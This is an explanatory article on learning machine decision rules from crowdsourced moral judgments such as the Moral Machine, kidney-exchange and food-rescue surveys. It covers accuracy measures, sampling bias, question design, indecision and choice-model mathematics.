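# Training AI on crowdsourced moral judgments, and how accuracy depends on the amount of data

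## Learning moral decisions from recorded human judgments

Crowdsourced moral judgments are answers that many people give, usually online, to questions about right and wrong. Researchers train statistical models on these answers to predict how people would judge cases they haven't been asked about. Some researchers then use the predictions to make decisions for a machine, such as whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable crash, which patient should get a donated kidney, or which charity should get a delivery of surplus food. The best-known collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that a group at the MIT Media Lab launched in June 2016.

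### One dilemma as data

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors two possible outcomes of a dilemma side by side and asks them to choose what a self-driving car should do. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) gives a fairly typical example, in which a car with no passengers has lost its brakes. If the car stays in its lane, it will kill a girl, an old woman and a dog, who are crossing the road illegally. If it swerves, it will kill an infant, a woman and a dog, who are crossing legally.

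The click records a judgment, which is one person's answer to one moral question, and the person who gives it is called a respondent. The judgment is also a pairwise comparison because the question offers exactly two options, so respondents cannot answer that both outcomes are equally bad.

Researchers describe each option in a dilemma by its features, which are recorded properties such as the number of girls it would save. The models receive these features as two columns of numbers, one per option, rather than the pictures.

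| Feature | Swerve | Stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Girls saved | 1 | 0 |
| Elderly women saved | 1 | 0 |
| Babies in strollers saved | 0 | 1 |
| Women saved | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs saved | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other 15 character types | 0 | 0 |
| Group saved is crossing illegally | 1 | 0 |
| Car has to swerve | 1 | 0 |

A label after the two lists records which option the respondent picked, say "stay". The judgment takes forty-five numbers, twenty-two for each option and one for the answer.

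A model turns each list into a single score, the option's utility. In the simplest kind of model, each feature has a weight, and an option's utility is the sum of the weights of its features. In an invented example, the weights are 1.2 for a baby, 1.0 for a girl, 0.7 for a woman, 0.2 for an elderly woman, 0.1 for a dog, −0.4 if the group is crossing illegally and −0.2 if the car has to swerve. Swerving then scores 0.7 and staying scores 2.0. The model predicts that people are more likely to choose an option the higher its utility is relative to the alternative, so here it gives staying the higher probability. The dogs add the same amount to both options, so they don't affect the prediction.

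In practice, training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of recorded judgments, called the training data, as well as possible. A model can fit its training data well and still fail on new judgments, so researchers set some judgments aside as held-out data and test the model on those. Agrawal and colleagues trained on 80 percent of their judgments, tested on the other 20 percent, and repeated this with five different splits. A prediction is correct if the model favours the option that the held-out respondent chose. Accuracy, in its simplest sense, is the share of predictions that are correct. With two options, random guessing has an accuracy of about 50 percent.

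### Where the proposal came from

Researchers turned to crowdsourced moral judgments as a way to shape a machine's ethics partly because the alternatives looked worse. The obvious alternative is to write ethical principles down and program them in. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) considers how this might work for the three main schools of Western moral philosophy. Rules about rights and duties are easy to implement but rigid. Maximizing good consequences takes complex calculations that may go wrong. Virtue is opaque, and a machine would need long training in it by a standard that nobody can state. All three approaches also face the problem of translating principles into actions. "Don't kill" does not specify which movements of a machine would amount to killing, and working that out in any situation seems to require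 something close to general intelligence.

Greene and colleagues wanted to express ethical principles as constraints and graded preferences, not learn them from a crowd. They looked to research on voting for ways to combine the preferences of many parties, but warned that aggregating preferences alone may lead to outcomes that follow no ethical principle. Their work links machine ethics to computational social choice, the field that studies algorithms for turning many people's preferences into one decision.

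Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) explicitly suggested learning from people's judgments in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. Their method, which the car dilemma illustrates, was to take morally relevant features from philosophy and psychology, ask people to judge a set of dilemmas, write each dilemma as a list of feature values, and train a classifier on the lists and judgments. They insisted on lists because they thought the language technology of the time could not handle dilemmas described in ordinary words. One of their options for handling disagreement about which factors matter was to model each person's moral values and combine the models' judgments by voting.

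Conitzer and colleagues also answered others' objection that a machine that learns its morals from people can never be better than people. They replied that combining many people's views may cancel out idiosyncratic mistakes, so the result could be morally better than any one contributor. They added that a classifier's judgments may end up differing from some of the labels it learned from. Their reply works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice that most respondents share remains in the average.

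Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a working system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They start from the lack of a formal specification of true ethical principles, which philosophers have debated for centuries. In earlier work on fairness in machine learning, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had conceded that without such principles one must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". But society is unlikely to agree on an approximation if ethicists cannot. Noothigattu and colleagues answer that agreement is unnecessary, because a system can collect people's differing opinions and aggregate them. They would have a self-driving car use the aggregated opinion only as a last resort, when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law leaves the matter open.

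### The Moral Machine

The data for that system came from a site built for a different purpose, to find out what people think. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain in *The Moral Machine Experiment* that an ordinary survey can test whether people would rather save many lives than few, or the young rather than the old. But combining a dozen such preferences produces millions of possible scenarios, far more than a conventional sample can cover. They therefore made the site more like a game, eventually offering it in ten languages, and it spread. Because its visitors chose to take part, they do not represent any country's population.

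A session consists of thirteen dilemmas. In each, the car must spare one group of one to five characters and kill another. There are twenty character types, among them a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, doctors, executives and athletes of both sexes, a dog and a cat. One dilemma is entirely random. The other twelve test six dimensions, two dilemmas for each: gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. To make a gender dilemma, the site's generator draws up to five matched pairs, such as a female athlete and a male athlete, and puts the women on one side and the men on the other. This procedure can produce 791 distinct groupings. The species procedure, which sets humans against an equal number of pets, can produce 193,038.

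The site then also randomizes which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues estimate that the site can generate about 26 million different dilemmas, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice. The pictures present everything as certain, for example that the woman is a doctor and that she will die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but say the project would have been intractable without it.

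Not every model uses all of this information. Noothigattu and colleagues give each option twenty-two features: the counts of the twenty character types, whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, and whether it is crossing legally. They also include the total number of characters. They leave out whether the car must swerve, so their model has no weight for a respondent's dislike of swerving itself. Agrawal and colleagues do include this, as a penalty on any group that the car can save only by swerving.

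The dataset's reported size also varies from paper to paper, partly because the site kept running while researchers were already analyzing its data. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about fourteen per person. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* cites an October 2017 count of over 30 million responses from more than three million people. Awad and colleagues later reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, the source of the usual "forty million" figure.

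The other reason is that researchers discard data they do not need. Agrawal and colleagues kept only dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, which left 15,226,477 judgments. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes the same restriction but has 12,478,340 judgments. Awad and colleagues base their main estimates on 35.2 million decisions, but to study differences between kinds of people they use the 492,921 respondents who filled in an optional survey. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* draws up a moral profile of each individual, so it keeps only the 51,122 people who answered all thirteen dilemmas and did not return to answer more, which gives about 665,000 judgments. "The Moral Machine dataset" can therefore mean sixty times more data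 in one paper than in another, and the number of people in a paper's sample does not show how many judgments it used.

### From answers to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues divide the work into four steps, and most projects in this area carry out some or all of them. The first step is data collection, in which people, called voters, compare pairs of options. In the second, learning, the researchers use each voter's comparisons to fit a model of that voter's preferences over every possible option, including ones the voter never saw. The third, summarizing, merges the individual models into one by averaging their weights. This happens in advance because a car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models. The fourth, aggregation, happens on the road, where the summary model stands in for all the voters and a voting rule picks the winner from the options the car faces. Agrawal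 and colleagues stop at the learning step. They fit one set of weights to everyone's pooled judgments because they want to explain how people judge rather than make decisions for a car.

### What "accuracy" can mean

Each of these steps can go well or badly, and researchers report success at quite different ones as "accuracy". Three quantities hide behind the word:

- Individual accuracy is the share of single held-out judgments that a model predicts correctly.
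- Majority accuracy is the share of held-out questions on which a model predicts the more common answer.
- Agreement between models is the share of cases in which one model picks the same option as another model.

The accuracy in the car example is individual accuracy. In their earlier paper, Agrawal and colleagues report individual accuracies from 57.1 percent, for a model in which every character counts the same, to 77.4 percent, for a neural network, which is a much more flexible kind of model.

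Majority accuracy can be far higher than individual accuracy on the same data. In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two hypothetical dilemmas, each put to a hundred people. Ninety choose to save the group on the left in the first, and sixty do in the second. A model that always predicts "left" gets 150 of the 200 judgments right, so its individual accuracy is 75 percent, but it gets both majorities right, so its majority accuracy is 100 percent. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a good model should also reproduce the ninety and the sixty, since a near-consensus and a narrow majority are different facts about people. Measuring majorities also takes many answers to the same question, and the Moral Machine has far more answers for some dilemmas than for others. By design, about two in thirteen of its decisions concern gender. These some six million decisions are spread over 791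 groupings (more if different signals and lanes are counted separately), whereas a fully random dilemma may have come up only once.

Noothigattu and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.2 percent on Moral Machine data, but this figure is easy to misread because it measures agreement between models. They generated 3,000 test cases and in each one compared the option the summary model preferred with the option that won a vote among rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two matched 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent of the time when there were ten. The comparison did not include any respondent's actual answers. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that they could not check the learning step in the same way, because nobody knows which option the real 1.3 million voters would choose together. The figure therefore measures how little is lost by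 averaging the individual models, and it could be just as high if those models represented the voters poorly. That may well be the case, since they concede that about fourteen comparisons per person may be too few to learn truly accurate models of individual voters.

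## Choosing the people and the questions

Before fitting a model, researchers decide how many comparisons each person will make. They also choose whom to ask, how to describe the options, which comparisons to show and which answers to accept. Collecting more data rarely fixes a mistake in these other choices, because more answers from the same kind of people to the same kind of question contain the same error.

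### Who answered the Moral Machine

About 70 percent of the Moral Machine's respondents are men, judging by the optional survey. Most went to college, and most are in their twenties or thirties.

Suppose a group makes up 50 percent of the public but 70 percent of a website's respondents. Within the group, 80 percent favour some option, against 40 percent of everyone else. Then 60 percent of the public favours the option, but 68 percent of the website's respondents do (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40). The 8-point error is the group's 20-point surplus among respondents multiplied by the 40-point gap in opinion, so it doesn't depend on the number of respondents.

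A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from chance in who responds. With 100 respondents, the 95 percent margin around the estimate of 68 percent is about plus or minus 9 points, so the range still includes the true 60 percent. With a million respondents, the margin is about 0.1 points, so the survey looks far more trustworthy even though its range excludes the true figure. The 8-point gap is selection bias, which doesn't shrink as more people answer.

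For the Moral Machine, the bias from sex alone is probably small, because men and women mostly agree. Awad and colleagues measure each preference as a difference in probability. For example, respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion each changed these differences by less than 10 points, and none reversed a preference. With a gap of less than 10 points between men and women, a 20-point surplus of men shifts an estimate by less than 2 points.

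Awad and colleagues also tried to correct for all the measured characteristics at once, though only for the United States. They sorted American respondents into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and compared the share in each cell with the Census Bureau's figures. They gave more weight to answers from cells with too few respondents and less to those from cells with too many. Twenty cells had no respondents, but less than 4 percent of the population falls into those cells. The reweighting made little difference except to the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, which was already one of the weakest.

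This is decent evidence that the main American results don't depend on the surplus of young men, but it can't show that the results hold for people who would never visit such a site. Reweighting uses the few sixty-year-old women who played an online game about fatal crashes to represent all women their age, and these players may be unusual in ways that a census doesn't record. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their sample may still resemble the people who matter most here, the tech-savvy internet users who are most likely to adopt driverless cars early. That defence is reasonable if the question is who will buy the cars, but poor for pedestrians, who can be hit by a driverless car even if they have no interest in the technology.

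Nationality matters more than sex does. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents (the largest had 448,125) and grouped them by the similarity of their preferences. Three clusters came out:

- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

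The preference for sparing the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents care less than the others about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and the physically fit. All three clusters have about the same moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally.

A "global" preference therefore depends on how much each country counts. Researchers can keep the mix of people who visited the site, which gives the United States a lot of influence. They can count every country equally, which gives Luxembourg as much influence as China. Or they can weight countries by population, so that China and India dominate. Awad and colleagues call each option both justifiable and open to criticism, and they kept the original mix of visitors. More data can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on whose roads the average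 will be applied to.

### Paid workers and people with a stake

An open website is the cheapest way to reach millions of people, but it gives researchers almost no control over who takes part or how carefully they answer. Two other projects recruited participants differently, and each focused on a decision that someone has to make in practice.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, how to prioritize patients in a kidney exchange. In such an exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm selects the swaps. Several sets of swaps are often equally large, so the algorithm needs a way to break ties. The researchers first asked workers which facts about a patient should count. They then described imaginary patients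 by age, drinking habits and other health problems, with two possible values for each, which gave eight kinds of patient. A few hundred workers compared these kinds in pairs, and the researchers turned the answers into a score for each.

In simulated exchanges, using these scores changed who received a kidney, compared with giving no patient priority. The exact scores mattered little as long as the eight kinds of patient stayed in the same order. This affects how much data to collect, because finding out which of two kinds ranks higher takes fewer answers than measuring the difference between them. But this system used the scores only to break ties. A system that weighed one high-scoring patient against two low-scoring ones would also depend on the sizes of the scores.

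Paying people lets researchers explain the task at length and discard careless answers. But crowd workers also select themselves, though for different reasons, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. They have no particular knowledge of transplants and nothing to lose from a bad answer.

In WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, researchers asked people affected by a food-rescue charity's decisions which organisation should get each donation of surplus food. The participants were a small group of donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. They compared possible recipients on factors such as travel time, poverty in the area and how recently the organisation had received food, and some answered as many as 100 comparisons. The researchers built a separate model for each participant to vote on that person's behalf, and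 the models predicted about 90 percent of the answers.

That figure is individual accuracy, and it looks impressive next to the 77.4 percent that Agrawal and colleagues' neural network reached on the Moral Machine. The two numbers measure quite different tasks, though. Agrawal and colleagues used one model for everybody, so it had to be wrong whenever two respondents disagreed about the same dilemma. A model of one person faces only that person's inconsistency. It also had several times as many answers per person to learn from. (Whether to spend a budget on more people or on more questions for each is a matter for the learning curves.)

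Selection bias takes another form when the participants are stakeholders. If theirs are the views that should count, there is no larger public to estimate, but someone still has to choose who takes part. If volunteers want short drives and recipient organisations want food to go where poverty is worst, the balance between the two groups will affect the result, just as the balance between men and women did in the invented example. WeBuildAI's advantage is that anyone can see and dispute this choice, whereas on an open website the mix of participants depends on who shares the link.

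### What the questions describe

A model can't learn how much weight to give a factor that is missing from the questions. The Moral Machine's scenarios, for example, never include the respondent's relatives. Awad and colleagues left out family ties because they had found in earlier work that these had little effect. If they were wrong, the forty million answers would not show it.

Respondents may also guess at details that a description leaves out. A survey about who should receive a kidney might give patients' ages but not whether they have children. Some respondents will assume that a thirty-year-old has small children and choose accordingly. The fitted weight for age then partly reflects that assumption. A hospital that applied the weight to a thirty-year-old it knew was childless would still be acting on the assumption that the patient had children.

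The opposite mistake is to include a feature that shouldn't count. To test social status, the Moral Machine's designers ranked characters into three levels: homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. Awad and colleagues say that this ranking reflects common perceptions and that they don't endorse it. But respondents still had to choose whether to kill the executive or the homeless person, and they couldn't answer that status should make no difference. Those who thought so had to choose on other grounds or at random. The rest spared the executive often enough to give status a clear positive effect.

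A German ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. This rule conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, which is to spare younger people over older ones.

A designer who agrees with the commission can leave age out of the questions, but respondents may then guess it from other details. The designer can instead state every character's age, fit the model and then set the weight for age to zero. This works reasonably well if the questions varied age independently of everything else, because the remaining weights then hardly change relative to one another. If the old characters were also usually the ones crossing illegally, the model could not separate the two effects, and removing the weight for age would leave part of its effect in the weight for crossing illegally.

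Freedman and colleagues' solution was to ask people which features are acceptable to consider before asking them to compare patients. This lets respondents reject a feature, which the Moral Machine did not allow. The crowd still decides, so the method helps against a feature that most people reject on reflection but not against a prejudice that they would defend. Whether prejudiced views should count at all depends on how the predictions will be used rather than on survey design.

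### Which comparisons to show

The mix of questions affects the results even when the people and features stay the same. For most of the time the Moral Machine ran, its gender dilemmas always set men against women, and its age dilemmas always set younger against older. The designers later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but kept them out of the main analysis. Awad and colleagues estimate that giving such dilemmas equal representation would halve the measured effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, and increase those of swerving, being a passenger and crossing legally. The 49-point preference for the young therefore holds only for dilemmas that set the young against the old. A model that compares the options' utilities is less affected by this, because features that are equal on both sides cancel out.

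The Moral Machine draws questions at random within its fixed dimensions. This keeps the features independent of one another and covers the whole range of cases, but it also wastes questions. In every session, respondents choose between humans and pets twice, and for most respondents the second answer is predictable from the first.

Active selection uses a respondent's earlier answers to choose the next question. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many extra years of life, from 1 to 64, would make a respondent favour a childless patient over a patient with children. Asking about the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so six questions are enough. Most questions drawn at random would fall where the answer is already clear. But if the respondent misreads the first question and answers it wrongly, every later question will fall in the wrong half of the range.

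Practical methods tolerate errors better because they never completely rule out any possible weights. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2026 paper by Bailey Flanigan of MIT and Michelle Si of Harvard, uses a fairly typical method in its simulations. The program keeps a collection of possible weights for the respondent, in which likelier weights appear more often. It draws 50 possible comparisons at random, estimates how much the answer to each would reduce uncertainty about the weights, and asks the one that should reduce it most. It then updates the collection and repeats. The most useful comparisons tend to be those on which different plausible weights give confident but opposite predictions.

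Active selection relies on the model being roughly right about people. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues examined this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). The method assumes that a respondent's preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, that the kind of model being fitted can represent them, and that answers contain little noise. Research in moral psychology gives reasons to doubt all of these assumptions. For example, people change their answers over time. Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who broke the assumptions and found that in some settings active selection did no better than choosing questions at random, or did worse. It remained useful when the instability and noise were small and the model was approximately right.

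The study used simulated people, so it doesn't show how often real respondents are bad enough to spoil the method. It does suggest the easy precaution of mixing in some random questions and measuring accuracy only on those. An active method selects the comparisons it can predict least well, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary cases.

### Priorities that span many cases

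Choosing people and questions more carefully doesn't help if no single comparison contains the needed information. Flanigan and Si argue that this is true of some of the most common moral wishes. For example, someone may want a rule for allocating kidneys to treat two ethnic groups proportionately, or to make sure that nobody always loses. These wishes are about the pattern of decisions, and a comparison between patient A and patient B shows only one decision.

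In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities, each of which assigns a utility to every decision rule. A decision rule specifies what to do in every possible case. Each priority also has a weight for its importance to the person, and the weights add up to 1. For example, a person might give a weight of 0.5 to saving as many people as possible, 0.3 to proportional treatment and 0.2 to protecting family.

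To answer a single comparison, the person has to translate these views about rules into a view about one case. The model does this by holding the decisions in all other cases fixed and measuring how much better one decision in this case serves a priority than the other. If the priority is to save as many people as possible, saving five rather than two is the same improvement whatever happened in the other cases. Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly separable. If the priority is to share things equally, the size of the improvement depends heavily on what was decided in the other cases.

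Their smallest example has two recipients, Ann and Bob, and two goods to hand out one at a time. An egalitarian gives a utility of 1 to any rule under which each person gets one good, and 0 to any rule under which one person gets both. Giving the first good to Ann raises the utility from 0 to 1 if the second is going to Bob, and giving it to Bob does the same if the second is going to Ann. A respondent who isn't told about the second good therefore has equally strong reasons to give the first good to Ann and to Bob, and these reasons cancel out.

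Now suppose the respondent is 90 percent egalitarian and 10 percent inclined to favour family, and Ann is a relative. The egalitarian part has no effect on either answer, so the family part makes the respondent lean towards Ann for both goods. A standard choice model fits these answers perfectly by putting all the weight on family, and the resulting rule gives Ann everything. By the respondent's own priorities, that rule scores 0.10 and sharing scores 0.95.

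Flanigan and Si prove more generally that if a priority's reasons balance exactly in this way on every comparison, a person who holds it and a person who doesn't will give answers with the same pattern of probabilities. The answers can differ only in how noisy they appear, and a model can't attribute that difference to the priority. No method of analysis can therefore recover the priority, even from unlimited answers to every possible comparison.

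When the reasons don't balance exactly, a standard model can detect the difference but still produce the wrong allocation. Suppose someone wants Ann to receive 60 percent of the goods and Bob 40 percent. With two goods, the closest a rule can come is one each. Flanigan and Si score a rule by the negative of its squared distance from the two target shares, which gives −0.02 for one each, −0.32 if Ann gets both and −0.72 if Bob does. If Bob is getting the other good, choosing Ann for this one raises the score by 0.70. If Ann is getting the other good, choosing Bob raises it by 0.30. On average, the reasons favour Ann by 0.20 for each good. The standard model therefore fits a mild but consistent preference for Ann and gives her everything again.

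The proof assumes that respondents weigh all the possible backgrounds evenly, but real respondents may instead picture a particular background, such as one in which people like Bob usually lose out, and answer to correct it. Their wish for fairness would then affect their answers, though the model would still wrongly represent it as a preference for Bob. The wish for fairness also disappears entirely from the answers only if the reasons for choosing each option balance exactly, which Flanigan and Si demonstrate in very small examples. For larger numbers of recipients, they show only that an egalitarian has reasons to choose either option in every comparison.

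Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by including the background in the question. WeBuildAI told participants how recently each organisation had received food, so a participant who wanted donations spread around could favour the one that had waited longest, and an ordinary choice model could learn a weight for waiting time. This works when a simple summary of past decisions, such as the time since the last donation, captures what people care about. A requirement to treat two patients alike when they differ only in ethnicity is harder to express this way, because it links two particular decisions that may be years apart.

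Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words before or during the comparisons. A program would turn each statement into a formula for scoring rules, and the comparisons would be used only to find the weights. They have not built this for the general case. The translation is a weak point, since "proportional" can mean keeping the average deviation small or keeping every deviation within a fixed limit, and the respondent may not have decided which. Priorities whose reasons balance exactly would still need another kind of question, such as a choice between two complete rules.

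### When respondents cannot decide

A survey that lets respondents answer "I can't decide" may give different results from one that forces a choice, even if researchers ignore the undecided answers or split them equally between the options. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested this with fifteen questions about who should receive a kidney. One group of 62 people could answer that a coin should decide, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. If undecided people, once forced to choose, divided between the patients in the same proportions as everyone else, the first group's remaining answers would give the same vote shares as the second group's. The researchers rejected that hypothesis. People who would have liked to flip a coin evidently divide differently from the rest when forced, so the two kinds of survey can favour a patient to different degrees.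 The study is small and its questions all concern kidneys, but many larger surveys make the same assumption about undecided people without testing it.

People can be undecided because nothing depends on the choice, as between a plastic bag and an old sandwich, or because so much does, as between one's mother and a thousand strangers. Flanigan and Si call the first state indifference and the second conflict. Their model separates them by adding up the reasons for each option without subtracting one total from the other. In invented examples, the reasons for the two options might total 0.45 and 0.40 in a case of conflict, and 0.08 and 0.03 in a case of indifference. The difference is 0.05 in both cases. A standard choice model uses only that difference, so in both cases it predicts about a 62 percent chance of choosing the favoured option at the noise level of their simulations.

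Some evidence suggests that conflict is common in practice. In interviews that Keswani and colleagues published in 2025, one participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would live ten more years and a patient without one who would live twenty. The participant worried about a child losing a parent and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si went through the transcripts of all 20 participants, each of whom had talked through three comparisons. They found signs of indecision in at least one comparison for 18 participants, and in two or more for 8. They counted hedging and self-correction, which are normal when people think aloud, so the figure of 18 is probably too high.

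Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with known weights on five features to test how forcing an answer affects a model. Each person compared candidates for some benefit, and the learning program treated every answer as the output of a standard choice model. When the simulated people were undecided, they used one of three habits to answer. The table shows the resulting loss as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

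| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important feature that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so someone who only wants good decisions in typical cases could tolerate forced answers, even from people who favour candidates like themselves. Forced answers are a bigger problem in the worst cases and for the weights themselves, whose total error was between 14 and 24 percent of the largest possible error. In 38 of the 40 runs, the weights made people who followed their most important feature look more single-minded than they were. In 35, they made people who favoured candidates like themselves appear to value their own characteristics. A researcher who publishes such weights as a description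 of what people value would be reporting how they answer when forced to choose.

Letting the simulated people report indecision avoided these distortions and also sped up learning. An ordinary answer shows that one side's reasons outweigh the other's, but not by how much. "I can't decide" shows that the two sides are nearly equal or that neither side's reasons are strong, which often narrows down the weights more. In a setting where indecision was moderately common, the program that used such reports brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a possible 2, after about 25 comparisons. With forced answers the error was still 0.16 after 100 comparisons, even though these simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the standard model assumes. Getting the error below 0.05 therefore took at most about a quarter as many comparisons when people could report indecision.

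Discarding the undecided answers was the worst approach, with an error of 0.34 after 100 comparisons. The discarded cases are the close ones, so the remaining answers are a distorted sample of the person's views. This fits what McElfresh and colleagues found with real people. Distinguishing indifference from conflict gave almost no extra benefit, so a single "can't decide" button would work nearly as well as two.

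The wording of that button still needs thought. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how language models choose between patients, offers the models "Flip a coin" in one experiment and statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" in another. A person could easily accept the statement about both patients but find the coin flip offensive.

The speed-up may also shrink outside a simulation. Flanigan and Si's simulated people report indecision accurately, apart from some noise, while real respondents may say they are undecided to avoid thinking. Their program also chose questions actively, aiming for a mix of easy and difficult ones, so a survey with random questions might gain less. In the setting where people were undecided most often, forced answers did better. That comparison favors forced answers, because it assumes that even when people can hardly ever decide, their forced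 answers reflect, on average, exactly how strongly their reasons support each option.

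## Fitting a model to the judgments

Most researchers fit their models to forced choices, even when a survey allows other answers. They usually start with a linear choice model, which has one weight per feature. Researchers have extended this model by adding moral rules and by giving each respondent separate weights. They have also compared it with neural networks, which can capture patterns that a weighted sum misses.

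### From utilities to probabilities

Suppose a car is about to hit two adults and can avoid them only by swerving into a child who is crossing illegally. In an invented model, the weights are 0.9 for a child, 0.6 for an adult, −0.5 for crossing illegally and −0.3 for having to swerve. Saving the child has a utility of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Saving the adults has a utility of 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9.

The most common choice model turns two utilities, u(A) and u(B), into a probability with the logistic formula:

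P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(B) − u(A)))

This gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 1 / 2.65, or 38 percent, that a respondent saves the child, and 62 percent that they save the adults. If the utilities are equal, each probability is 50 percent. A larger gap between the utilities moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 100 percent, but they never reach those values.

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. One way to justify it is to suppose that respondents don't perceive utilities exactly. Each option's utility gets a random error, and the respondent picks whichever option then looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the logistic ones. If they follow the ordinary normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues use. They give each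 option's error a variance of ½, so the difference between two errors has a variance of 1, and the formula becomes:

P(A over B) = Φ(u(A) − u(B))

Here Φ(d) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d. The normal model fitted to the same answers has weights about 1.6 times smaller than the logistic model's, so it also gives the child a 38 percent chance. With the logistic model's weights, it would give Φ(−0.5), or 31 percent. The two models differ slightly on chains of comparisons. If people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, they should prefer A to C 88 percent of the time under the logistic model and 89 percent under the normal one. Only a very large survey could detect that difference, so the choice between the models is mostly a matter of convenience.

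The assumptions that the two forms share matter more: two adults count exactly twice as much as one, a child counts the same whoever else is on that side of the road, and only the difference between the two totals matters. Because of this last assumption, these models can't distinguish conflict from indifference. Flanigan and Si prove that standard choice models are exactly the special case of their own model in which every priority can be used to judge each case separately and all the reasons are combined into one difference in score.

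### Finding the weights

Fitting a model means finding the weights under which the recorded answers are most probable. The probability that the model gives to all the answers together is the likelihood. If one respondent saves the adults in the example and another saves the child, the likelihood under the invented weights is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. Multiplying millions of such numbers would give a result too small for a computer to store, so researchers add up logarithms:

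log-likelihood = the sum, over all judgments, of log F(w · (x − z))

In this formula, w is the list of weights, and x and z are the feature lists of the chosen and rejected options. The product w · (x − z) is therefore the difference between the two options' utilities. F is the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model and Φ in the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

The log-likelihood is easy to maximize because it is concave, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere. The logarithm of either curve is concave, and so is a sum of concave functions. A program can therefore start from any weights and move uphill without getting stuck on a lower peak. This made it practical for Noothigattu and colleagues to fit 1.3 million models, one for each voter.

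Easy optimization doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. One of their 23 features is the total number of characters, which is the sum of the twenty character counts. Adding 0.1 to the weight for the total and subtracting 0.1 from each of the twenty character weights changes no prediction, so even unlimited data can't determine these weights separately. This is harmless if the model is used only for prediction, but misleading to anyone interpreting the weights.

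The shortage of answers is a worse problem. With about fourteen comparisons and 23 weights, some set of weights will usually match all of the voter's choices. Scaling up those weights makes the model more confident in answers it already gets right, so the likelihood keeps rising and has no maximum. The fitted weights then depend on when the program stops or on a penalty added for large weights. Pooling everybody's answers solves this, since a few dozen weights are easy to estimate from millions of judgments, but the model then no longer captures differences between people.

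### What the utility scale means

Suppose people choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time. Under the logistic formula, the young patient's utility must be about 2.2 higher, because the odds are 9 to 1 and e^2.2 is about 9. Utilities of 2.2 and 0 give the same predictions as 102.2 and 100. The ratio between two utilities is therefore meaningless, and it can't show that the young patient is worth nine times as much, or any other multiple.

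A large difference in utility shows that people answer a question consistently, which they may do because the stakes are high or because the question is easy. For example, if 99 percent of people would rather receive $101 than $100, the difference in utility is 4.6. That is about twice the difference between the two patients, although only a dollar depends on the answer.

This consistency sets the scale for the whole model. If every weight in the car example were twice as large, the options would stay in the same order, but the child's chance would fall from 38 to 27 percent. If the weights were half as large, it would rise to 44 percent. Careless respondents therefore shrink all the weights, even if they have the same priorities as careful ones. Disagreement between respondents has much the same effect in a model of everyone's pooled answers. A 90 percent preference could mean that nine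 people in ten always choose the young patient, or that everybody does nine times out of ten, and the fitted weight can't distinguish between the two.

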